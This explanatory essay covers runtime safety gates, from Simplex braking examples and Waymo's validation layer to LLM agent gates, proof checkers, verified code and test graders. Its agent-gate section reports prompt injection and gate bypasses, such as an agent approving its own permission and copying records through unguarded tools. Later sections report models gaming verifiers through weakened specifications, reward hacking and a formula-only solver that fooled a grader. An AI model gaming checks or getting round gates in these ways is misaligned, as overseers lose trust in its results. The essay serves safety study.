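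Most control problems have no such test. Nobody can look at one small movement of an aircraft's elevator and tell whether it is the correct one. Simplex replaces the question of whether a command is correct with an easier one, whether the aircraft could still recover after it:

1. A complex controller that nobody has verified proposes a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to, and tests whether a verified controller could still keep the system stable from there.
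3. If it could, the command takes effect, however clumsy it may be.
4. If it could not, the monitor rejects the command and the verified controller takes over.

Sha writes that a command that passes gets "the benefit of doubt". The monitor therefore needs only a specification of which states the verified controller can handle, not a standard for good flying.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal one is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary one uses control laws from the older 747, and the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of states that the secondary one can stabilise. Sha trusts the 747 laws because they are simple and had been in use for over 25 years, which is good evidence but not a proof.

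### A car that must always be able to stop

A car gives a simple example of the monitor's test. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 5 m/s². A learned planner proposes a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds, and the fallback is to brake fully until the car stops. The stopping distance for a car at speed v that brakes at rate b is v²/(2b), which here is 400/10 = 40 metres.

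The planner now proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. During that time the car would cover

20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reach 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m. The gate therefore admits the proposal only if at least 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 m of road are free. With 45 m free, the car accelerates. With 42 m free, the gate rejects the proposal and the car brakes, stopping with 2 m to spare.

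A simpler gate might test only whether the proposed action itself causes a collision. With 10 m of free road, accelerating for 0.1 seconds would pass that test, because the car covers only 2.01 m. The car would then hit the obstacle at about 18 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

The stricter test works because a car that has enough room to stop still has enough after each decision. The gate admits a proposal only if the car would still have room to stop afterwards, and when it rejects one, the car brakes within the room it already has. A car that starts with enough room therefore never reaches the obstacle, however the planner chooses its proposals.

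### Rejecting an action, restricting the choice, or changing the action

Simplex is often confused with two related designs, shields and safety filters, and usage varies. Zheng and colleagues, for example, group "shielding or switching" in a single runtime layer around a foundation model. The three designs behave differently if the car has 42.5 m of free road, slightly less than the planner's proposal needs.

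Under Simplex, the gate rejects the proposal and the car brakes at 5 m/s².

A shield is a technique from reinforcement learning that keeps a learned component from taking unacceptable actions. Engineers use a safety rule and a model of the surroundings to work out in advance which actions are acceptable in each state. The shield either removes the other actions before the component chooses or replaces an unacceptable choice afterwards. For example, if a planner can choose accelerations of −5, 0, 1 and 2 m/s² and 2 is unacceptable, the shield removes 2 and the planner picks among the rest. A shield can also protect a system during training, when the learner tries bad actions to see what happens. But a component that never experiences the results of bad actions may not learn to avoid them, so it can be unsafe without the shield.

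A safety filter looks for the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. For an acceleration a, the distance needed is

(2 + 0.005a) + (20 + 0.1a)²/10 = 42 + 0.405a + 0.001a²

Setting this equal to 42.5 gives an acceleration of about 1.23 m/s² instead of 2 m/s². The passengers would hardly notice, whereas full braking might throw them forward.

Filters suit actions that lie on a numerical scale. They don't suit a choice between penicillin and another antibiotic, because there is no intermediate option. Even for a dose, changing the number can be the wrong response. If the hospital's model drafts an order for 4,000 milligrams of a drug with a maximum dose of 1,000, a filter would cut the dose to 1,000 and pass the order on. But a draft that far off suggests that the model misread the chart, and the patient may not need the drug at all. Rejecting the order sends the case to a doctor, who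 can check whether the patient needs it.

### What the gate depends on

The argument for the braking gate relies on four conditions, which apply to gates in general:

- no action takes effect without passing the gate;
- every admitted action leaves the fallback available;
- the fallback is itself safe;
- the gate has good enough information about the current state.

A gate between the planner and the motor cannot block commands from a parking feature that has its own connection to the motor. A bug in the planner could also defeat the gate if the two share memory, for example by overwriting the braking rate of 5 m/s² with 50. The gate would then calculate a stopping distance of 4 m and approve nearly every command. Sha therefore requires the monitor and the simple controller to be protected from faults in the unverified software.

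**Availability.** The calculation assumes that braking starts immediately. If the computer takes half a second to switch to the fallback, the car travels another 10.1 m at 20.2 m/s, so the gate should have required 52.9 m of free road. Sha lists prompt switching as a separate requirement, timeliness. The road must also stay free until the car stops. An oncoming car at 10 m/s would cover about 41 m of it in that time.

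**A safe fallback.** On a wet road the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s². A car that the gate admitted with exactly 42.81 m free would then hit the obstacle at 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). Worn brakes have the same effect, because the controller is verified only for a car that behaves as the engineers assumed. Stopping can be dangerous even when the brakes work perfectly, for instance on a railway crossing.

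**Information.** A gate cannot react to a pedestrian whom the sensors miss, but it can allow for small measurement errors. If the measured speed may be off by 0.5 m/s and the measured distance by 2 m, the gate can use the worst case for both, which raises the required distance from 42.81 m to about 46.9 m. This works only if the maximum errors are known, but in a modern car the free distance often comes from a neural network. Zheng and colleagues propose that perception components report their uncertainty and output "unknown" in conditions they weren't built for. A gate could then treat an unknown stretch of road as occupied.

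The gate can also contain bugs. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, studied Copilot, a tool with which NASA engineers write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. An engineer describes the conditions to watch for in a compact language, and Copilot translates the description into C code. In just under a year, Scott and colleagues built a verifier that proves, for each monitor, that the description and the C code behave identically. It uncovered several bugs in Copilot, including code that could misuse memory and a sign function that returned 1 instead of 0 when given zero. The developers have fixed these bugs. The verifier does not check whether the engineer described the right conditions, which requires validation.

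### Waymo's validation layer

The most prominent deployed system of this general kind is in Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories (paths and the car's speed along them) and a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that checks them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

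This resembles Simplex, but Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" among its techniques, so it is not a verified monitor in Sha's sense. Some parts, such as a test of whether the car can brake in time, may well be simple enough to prove correct, but neither post mentions a proof. The layer is also only partly independent. According to the December post, the foundation model that generates trajectories also generates signals for validating them, so an object that the model fails to detect could be missing from both the trajectories and the signals. Neither post gives the share of trajectories that the layer rejects or describes what the car does after a rejection.

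Waymo presents the layer as a reason to distrust "end-to-end" systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that such systems alone did not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that Waymo has a competitive interest in the argument. Its rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems, and strict standards would favour Waymo because it has the longest record.

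That record is very good. Waymo's safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. For crashes with any reported injury the reduction is 82%, but it varies a lot by type of crash:

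| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo raises the human injury benchmark to account for crashes not reported to police, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

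An outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, also found a large reduction in crash rates. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. The cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower, based on 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

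Part of the difference in injuries arises because there are fewer people in driverless cars to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger in the automated car. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the first figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. This correction applies to injuries per crash, so one cannot simply subtract it from Waymo's per-mile figures. It also cannot explain Teoh and colleagues' result, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt.

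None of these studies shows how much the validation layer contributes, because none compares the same car with and without it. Waymo's cars also differ from ordinary ones in having lidar, radar and detailed maps, and their software is never drunk or tired. The same 3 serious crashes would remain whether the layer prevented 1 of the 4 that the planner alone would have caused, or 297 of 300. Waymo could narrow down the layer's contribution by replaying rejected trajectories in its simulator and publishing how many end in a collision.

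### Gates for language-model agents

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a command that sends a record or deletes a file. A gate between the agent and the tools can therefore check the calls, but their order makes this harder because several harmless calls can together do something forbidden.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from military medical evacuation. An agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and amends the cargo list. The cargo field still looks ordinary, but the free text next to it now mentions ammunition. The agent then sends the aircraft across the line. A medical aircraft may cross the line, and an aircraft may carry ammunition, but an aircraft under medical protection may not do both at once.

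Their gate keeps a running model of the situation. For every call, it works as follows:

1. It applies the call to a copy of that model.
2. Three monitors examine the result. One deals with places, including where data can travel, another with the order and timing of events, and the third with the content of text.
3. If the monitors find no violation, the gate carries out the call for real. Otherwise it discards the copy and returns the reason for the refusal, so that the agent can try something else.

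The prediction step uses the same idea as the braking example and takes about five microseconds per call. The full gate stopped all nine hand-written attacks and allowed all nine legitimate sequences. A simpler gate that checked each call in isolation let through two thirds of the attacks and refused a third of the legitimate sequences. Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the rules and the attacks, which makes the perfect score less surprising. The text monitor also matches only a fixed list of words, so an attacker could get past it by using another word for the ammunition.

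A larger test used a simple scripted planner with no information about the rules for sharing medical records. Over 400 simulated missions, it broke the rules in 77% without the gate and in none with it. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with hostile instructions planted in its input. It reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the gate and in none of 12 with it. Twelve runs are too few to establish a low failure rate, and a stronger model might find ways around the gate.

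Kekatos and colleagues looked for ways around their own gate and found two. The gate checked where records could go, but three tools that created, copied or summarised records skipped that check. An agent that could not send a record to a forbidden computer could make a copy there instead. The agent also had access to the tool that grants permission to release records, so it could approve its own request. Both are failures of the bypass condition, and neither involved a mistake in the rules. They fixed the problems by testing every tool that can place a record and by recording who grants each permission. They found the three unguarded tools partly by accident, in one case because an agent came across the gap during a test run, and they don't claim to have found every gap.

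Some requirements are too vague for rules like these. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that manages cloud computers and has to fix a database that isn't responding. The agent proposes opening the database to the whole internet. It has permission to change the firewall, and the command is valid, but this is a terrible way to fix a connection problem. In the proposed design, several language models with different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, review the proposal and the evidence behind it, and each signs a vote. A separate gate executes the change only if the signatures are valid and the votes meet a threshold that rises with the possible damage.

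On held-out scenarios with a clear right answer, a single reviewing model approved 18.5% of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. The panel added a median of 1.5 to 4.1 seconds, depending on the level of risk. That delay is tolerable for a firewall change but too slow for a car that has to decide within 0.1 seconds. The signatures can guarantee that no change goes through without the panel's approval, but the panel can still be wrong, and an attacker can plant instructions in the evidence that the reviewers read.

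*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models should not make consequential safety decisions, because a learned model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never seen. The paper comes from a company that sells an alternative. In the company's system, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the final decision comes from a validated physical simulation or algorithm. The paper also cites documents from nuclear, aviation and space bodies that favour an independent runtime check, though these range from a proposed rule to research papers and do not form a single binding standard.

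Their objection is strong when a validated reference exists, as it does for a satellite's orbit. But no equation determines whether a firewall change is a sensible response to a database fault, so a model's judgment may be the best check available. An organisation can also combine the two approaches. For example, it can write a rule that no agent may ever open a database to the internet, and send the panel only the proposals that comply.

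### The cost of refusing too much

Sha's sorting example shows how quickly rejections reduce the benefit of the complex component. Suppose the fast program takes 1 second and bubble sort takes 100. If the gate rejects 10% of the results, the average time is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11 seconds, eleven times as long as the fast program alone.

Needless rejections can also cause harm. Suppose one in 100,000 of a planner's proposals would lead to a crash, and the gate blocks every one of them by triggering an emergency stop. Suppose also that one in 1,000 emergency stops causes a rear-end collision. If the gate wrongly rejects 1% of proposals, needless stops cause one crash per 100,000 proposals, as many as the gate prevents. The gate might still be worthwhile if the crashes it prevents are worse, but not if it wrongly rejects many more proposals.

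Waymo's smallest improvement in the table is in rear-end crashes, most likely because a car has little control over the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were themselves rear-ended 40% less often. Needless braking may cause some of these crashes, but if so, the cars' other advantages more than make up for it.

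In Kekatos and colleagues' 400 missions, the gate cut the share that achieved their goal from 100% to 85%. No permitted destination was reachable in any of the 60 abandoned missions, so the refusals were correct and the losses came from the rules, not from errors by the gate. The results look worse in the Llama runs, where the gate refused an average of 4.6 calls per run even without hostile instructions, although only one of the 12 runs without the gate broke a rule.

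Testers who try only attacks can easily miss that a gate refuses legitimate requests. An early version of Kekatos and colleagues' gate looked up permissions for one kind of data connection under the wrong name. Their hand-written attack on that connection had no permission, so the gate correctly refused it and the error stayed hidden. When the researchers generated legitimate requests that did have permission, the gate refused all 33.

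Better information can let a gate permit more actions without making it less safe. The braking gate treats whatever is ahead as a wall. If it is a car also travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will cover at least 25 m before stopping, so the required gap falls from 42.81 m to about 17.8 m. This makes driving in city traffic practical. But the guarantee now depends on the car ahead stopping no faster than its brakes allow, so it fails if that car hits a wall.

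## Checking generated code, plans and text

The braking gate worked because nothing bypassed it, a safe fallback was always available, and it had enough information about the car and the road. A gate for a computer program, a treatment plan or a letter to a patient needs the same three conditions, but often they cannot all be met.

A gate works best on mathematical proofs, because the file contains everything needed to check the proof, and rejecting it only leaves the question open, which harms nobody. Software is harder to check because the code does not show what the program will encounter in use, such as on a hospital ward. The hospital can usually return to the previous version, unless the new one has deleted records. Prose is the hardest, because whether a letter to a patient is true depends on facts outside the letter, and the harm cannot be undone by retracting it once the patient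 has acted on it.

The available checks also differ in how much their acceptance shows. Here they are, roughly from strongest to weakest:

| Check | What acceptance shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds for every input it covers | Whether the statement is the right one |
| Plan validator | The plan works in a written model of the domain | Whether the model matches the world |
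| Test suite | The program gave acceptable results on the inputs tried | All other inputs |
| Translation into logic | A formal version of the text is consistent with formal rules | Whether the translation is faithful |
| Comparison with sources | A source appears to support each claim | Whether the source is right, and what the text omits |
| Statistical filter | False claims survive in at most a chosen share of texts | Which texts those are |
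| Classifier or model judge | Another model found nothing wrong | How often that model is mistaken |

The order is only rough, because a thorough test suite can be worth more than a proof of a trivial property.

### Proof checkers

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 with one multiplication. Proof checkers likewise rely on a proof being easier to check than to find. A formal proof spells out every step, and the checker confirms that each follows from earlier steps by one of a small number of rules.

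Compilers do something similar for much weaker properties. In a language with types, the compiler rejects a program that tries to multiply a patient's name by a dose. This check happens before the program runs and holds for every patient, but it does not catch a program that wrongly multiplies the dose by ten.

The clearest case of an untrusted generator with a trusted checker is from November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, far more than anyone could read. One day later, the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, announced that they had full confidence in it. Their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),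 gives four grounds:

1. The statement is correct. Mathlib already contained a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people did this independently and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the one in Mathlib.
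4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check used an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. This is another instance of the bypass condition. A proof can also get past a checker by adding a false assumption, from which anything follows. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, therefore lists the axioms behind the main theorems and finds only Lean's three standard ones. Sutherland also reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that one of the independent checkers processed the full proof in under 28 minutes.

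The checker can have bugs too. Lean checks every proof with a small trusted program called the kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that few serious kernel bugs were found for many years, until AI models became good at finding them and the number rose briefly in 2026, in Lean and in other proof assistants. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. One response was to run more checkers, in the hope that a bug in one is absent from the others. A public list now includes 36. The other response was to verify the checkers themselves. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

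### What people still have to read

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. It gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The Lean version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

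People would notice that mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong. A file can also prove something true but different from what readers expect. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed it.

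The amount a person must read to check what a formal proof establishes varies enormously and has little to do with the proof's length. Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of this conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of computing certain polynomials, takes about 73,000 lines of Lean. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes 13 million lines, which it wrote in 11 days (Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026)), but the theorem's statement takes only a line or two. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in one AI-generated library. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.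 The best evidence that the statement is right is that an AI managed to prove it.

Anyone can check a large proof in principle, but it also takes a more powerful computer than a laptop. The same author ran out of memory compiling the Fermat proof and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Programs that come with proofs

Proof checkers can check generated software. In the vericoding benchmark of September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues asked language models for programs with proofs. A script searched for known ways of cheating, and the verifier then checked the proof. If either check failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually for up to five attempts in total.

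| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Dafny and Verus pass the routine logic to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to supply more of the proof itself. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models did badly in Lean mostly because they had learned it from mathematics rather than programs. In Verus, the model also has to handle machine limits, such as numbers too large for the memory set aside for them.

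The models in the table are more than a year old, and progress on such tasks has been fast. On an older test, where the program is supplied and only the missing parts of the proof must be written, the best model solved 68% in June 2024 and 89% a little over a year later. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, improved results in Lean without changing the model. A surrounding program split each problem into smaller goals and sent the verifier's errors back for repair, which raised the pass rate on a pilot set from 46% to 69%. It also solved 7 of 42 previously unsolved tasks from a larger set. But these programs are typically under 100 lines long. Tan also built a test from a real cryptography library, where one task can require more than a hundred supporting proofs, and describes the first results on it as weak.

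When the verifier rejects a program, the hospital keeps its old one, so a low success rate is not a safety problem in itself. The greater safety concern is that the verifier may accept a program that doesn't do what people wanted.

### A correct proof of a useless program

Suppose the hospital wants a program that schedules a patient's doses of a painkiller. The doses must be at least six hours apart, so somebody writes that down as the specification. In simplified Dafny, a model could answer:

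```
method Schedule(doses) returns (times)
  ensures any two times are at least 6 hours apart
{
  times := [];
}
```

A program for scheduling painkiller doses returns an empty schedule, so the patient gets no painkiller. The verifier still accepts the program because it checks that no two doses are less than six hours apart, and an empty schedule meets that condition.

The hospital could also require one time for each dose, but a program that schedules the second dose for next year would still pass. Requiring all the times to fall on the same day rules this out, but then no program can handle six doses, which need at least 30 hours. The verifier will reject every attempt until somebody limits the number of doses. Letting the model write that limit is risky, because it could set the number of doses to zero and return to the empty schedule.

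Tan gives examples of real models getting a program verified only by replacing the required result with `true`, which every program satisfies, or by adding a condition that the input is empty. Comparing the specification before and after catches this kind of cheating, but doesn't help when the specification was weak to begin with. In one experiment, Tan trained a small model by rewarding it when the verifier accepted its programs, unless it had changed the specification. Its verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but part of the increase came from exploiting weak specifications. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model see the verifier's feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results can't be compared directly because the task sets differ, but the first clearly overstated what the model had learned.

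Bursuc and colleagues looked for the same problem by hand, inspecting five successful programs for each language and source of problems. They judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language. The sample is small, but if about a quarter of accepted programs solve a different problem from the intended one, the specifications need at least as much attention as the proofs. Such errors are tolerable in a benchmark, where an easier task is still usable, but not in a program that a hospital installs.

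### Plans and their critics

A plan is in some ways easier to check than a program. A program has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet, while a plan is a fixed list of steps, so a validator can go through all of them. It needs a domain model, which lists for every action what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. Suppose the hospital's model drafts this plan:

1. Give the patient penicillin.
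2. Check the patient's allergies.
3. Record the treatment.

If the domain model lists a completed allergy check as a precondition for giving a drug, the validator stops at step 1 and reports the missing condition. The language model can then swap the first two steps and try again.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher, and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2024 under the name LLM-Modulo. They argued that language models could not plan reliably alone but were good at suggesting candidate plans. A set of external critics would test each candidate and report any problems to the model until a plan passed or the attempts ran out. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the claim that they cannot plan reliably is less convincing now, but the case for external critics does not depend on it. If the critics are sound, a worse generator only makes the search longer. The repair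 loops in the vericoding experiments work the same way, with the verifier as the critic, and Tan's results show that better use of the verifier's reports can improve a model's results without changing the model.

The domain model is the weak point, because the validator cannot detect a danger that is missing from it. Somebody also has to write this model, which is practical for a warehouse or a circuit but much harder for a request such as "organise my mother's care after her operation".

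Industrial plants fall somewhere in between, because they have written procedures and simulators but also faulty sensors and operators with different responsibilities. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a way of evaluating the actions that language models recommend there. They separate the diagnosis from the action. A model can correctly identify a loss of cooling in a chemical reactor and still recommend something that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect measurement, or exceeds its authority. Each recommendation has to pass five groups of checks, which cover:

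- whether the record is complete;
- whether the evidence is valid;
- whether the model understood the hazard;
- whether the action is permitted;
- what the action is likely to do to the plant.

A failure in any group makes the action ineligible, however well it does in the others. Under a simple average, an action that would blow up the reactor could get zero for its physical consequences and full marks in the other four groups, and its average of 80% might look like a good score.

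Misra and colleagues have built only two plant profiles so far, one for a reactor and one for a distillation column, and they do not present the framework as a certified safety system. It evaluates recommendations offline and does not intercept a model's commands to plant equipment. But it accepts "hold", "verify" and "escalate" as proper answers, which a test that rewards only completed tasks would count as failures.

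### Tests and the defects in them

Most generated code comes with neither a proof nor a domain model, so people test it on examples. Passing shows only that the code works on those examples. Bursuc and colleagues mention that testing failed for 25 years to expose a serious security flaw in Bash, a program that comes with many Unix-like operating systems.

The tests can also be wrong about the examples they do cover. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had coding agents repair scientific software that no longer ran, and rebuild engines such as circuit simulators and accounting systems from public descriptions. They graded the results with programs the agents never saw. While building and auditing these graders, they found 28 defects in them, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had first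 blamed the model in all but one of the 28 cases.

Some of the false rejections occurred because the grader required more accuracy than the method that the specification required could deliver. Others occurred because the specification omitted a detail. For example, three models independently produced identical foreign-currency figures that disagreed with the reference answer, which contained a scale factor that the specification had never defined.

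The more serious of the two false acceptances involved a program for calculating how a fluid flows. A genuine solver usually divides space into a grid and calculates the flow from cell to cell. The specification included the exact formulas for the test cases, and one agent wrote a 134-line program with no grid that only evaluated those formulas. The program also reported a perfect score on a measure of whether fluid appears from nowhere, and the grader accepted that score without calculating it independently. The program originally failed because one of its outputs had the wrong name. When the researchers changed the name without altering the calculation, the program passed every check.

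The three strongest models had written real solvers, so their passing grades were in a sense deserved. But the grader could not distinguish real solvers from other code, and Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that passing it showed a model could solve such equations.

The other false acceptance is a smaller version of the averaging problem. A set of circuit designs passed if at least 90% were correct. The set had 13 designs and 12 were correct (92%), so it passed even though the grader had proof that the thirteenth was wrong. This tolerance makes sense for noisy measurements, but not when a failure is a definite error.

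The ratio of 24 to 2 does not show that false acceptances are rare. When a strong model fails a task, someone investigates and may find that the test is at fault, but there is usually no reason to investigate a pass. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the tests it had audited in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real software problems for testing coding agents, rejected correct solutions. A hospital that used such tests to decide which software to accept would keep sending good software back for repair.

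Liu and colleagues recommend three habits that would help with any test suite. The first is to solve each task in the way the specification prescribes and see whether the result passes. The first use of this check exposed four unreachable thresholds. The second is to investigate the test when separate solutions agree with one another but not with the expected answer. Such agreement doesn't prove the test wrong, because models can share errors. In one case, four models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The third is to recompute every important quantity from the program's actual output and never rely on the value the program reports.

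Language models increasingly write the checks as well. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short Python program for each of 4,707 false claims in undergraduate mathematics, to check proposed counterexamples. For example, to accept 2 as a counterexample to "every prime number is odd", a program has to confirm that 2 is prime and not odd. The programs take shortcuts, such as trying a limited number of cases, so they are not sound in general. One of the researchers judged 177 of the programs' decisions by hand and found that 99 of the 101 accepted counterexamples were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected ones were invalid.

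This is a good result for checks that no human wrote, though an outside auditor would have been better than an author. The result also depends on the form of the question, because a counterexample is a single short object that must meet exact conditions. Most writing is longer and has no exact conditions to check it against.

### Comparing text with sources

Suppose the hospital's model writes a letter that summarises a patient's stay for the family doctor. Some of the letter is easy to check, because a program can confirm that every drug name, date and dose in it also occurs in the chart. The check can be sound for that property, but a letter that passes could still match a dose from the chart with the wrong drug.

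For the rest, developers usually break the text into separate claims, search the source for relevant passages, and ask a model whether the passages support each claim. For the claim "The patient tolerated the new drug well", the search might return a nurse's note of "no complaints overnight". Deciding whether that note supports the claim takes judgment, so the check is only as reliable as the model's judgment.

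Even a perfect comparison would show only that the letter agrees with the chart, so this check would also miss an allergy that was never recorded. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a letter that leaves out a dangerous blood result may contain no unsupported claims. Catching them means starting from the chart and checking that the letter mentions everything it should, which requires a list of what matters to a family doctor.

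### Translating text into logic

A stricter approach is to translate the text and the rules into formal statements and have a solver look for a contradiction. The solver can be as trustworthy as a proof checker, but a language model usually does the translation.

The instruction "no more than four tablets in a day" can be translated as a limit per calendar date or as a limit for any period of 24 hours. Under the first translation, a patient could take four tablets at 11 p.m. and four more at 1 a.m. A letter recommending this would pass the solver's check, even though every step of the solver's reasoning would be correct.

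Bursuc and colleagues found that 15% of translations were poor, even though most of the specifications were translated from one formal language to another, where both sides have an exact meaning. Translations from ordinary English probably go wrong more often. Translation can also be slow, even for experts. Tan mentions an advanced mathematics project in which a team needed a month to translate the statement of one key theorem into Lean. Policies that change rarely, such as who qualifies for a refund, may justify that kind of effort because people can reuse the translated rules. That much effort is impractical for each new letter, which the model still has to translate.

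### A statistical guarantee for claims

If no check can establish that each claim is true, conformal methods can still limit how often false claims get through, and they make few assumptions. They need a confidence score for each claim, which may come from comparing the claim with a source or from the model itself, and a set of texts in which people have marked the false claims.

Suppose pharmacists mark 99 letters. For each letter, the hospital notes the highest score of any false claim, or zero if every claim was true. It takes the 90th smallest of these 99 numbers as its threshold. From then on, it deletes every claim that scores at or below it.

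A new letter will keep a false claim only if its highest false score is above the threshold. If the new letter comes from the same mix of cases as the 99, that score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined order. Only the top 10 places are above the threshold, so the chance is at most 10%. In general, for n marked letters and an acceptable error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

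This holds even if the scores are bad. False claims will then often get high scores, so the threshold will rise and the filter will delete most of each letter. In the extreme case the filter deletes everything, and the result still holds because an empty letter contains no errors.

The guarantee holds only on average, so, like an average test result, it can hide frequent errors in a small group. If 1% of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, every letter about them could still contain a false claim without breaking the 10% limit. The guarantee also fails when the mix of cases changes, for example because the hospital opens a new ward. Deleting claims can itself mislead readers. "Take this drug twice a day. Stop if you develop a rash" becomes more dangerous if the filter removes the second sentence because of low confidence, even though the remaining claim is true and the guarantee still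 holds.

### Safety classifiers and model judges

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a category of text, such as instructions for making weapons. It can examine the user's request, the answer, or both, and it produces a score. The developer chooses a threshold above which the system blocks the answer. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so a claim that a classifier catches 99% of harmful answers means little without the number of harmless ones it blocks.

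Classifiers use little enough compute to run on every message, and they can cover categories that nobody could write down as rules. But if a classifier accepts a text, we know only that the text did not look enough like the harmful examples it was trained on. Classifiers work best when the harm is in the text itself, which it isn't in a typical phishing email.

A model judge is more flexible. It is a general language model that receives an output and some criteria, and gives a verdict with reasons. The panel that reviewed changes to cloud computers in the previous section was made up of these judges. It had specific evidence to examine and a fairly definite question to answer, and it did well.

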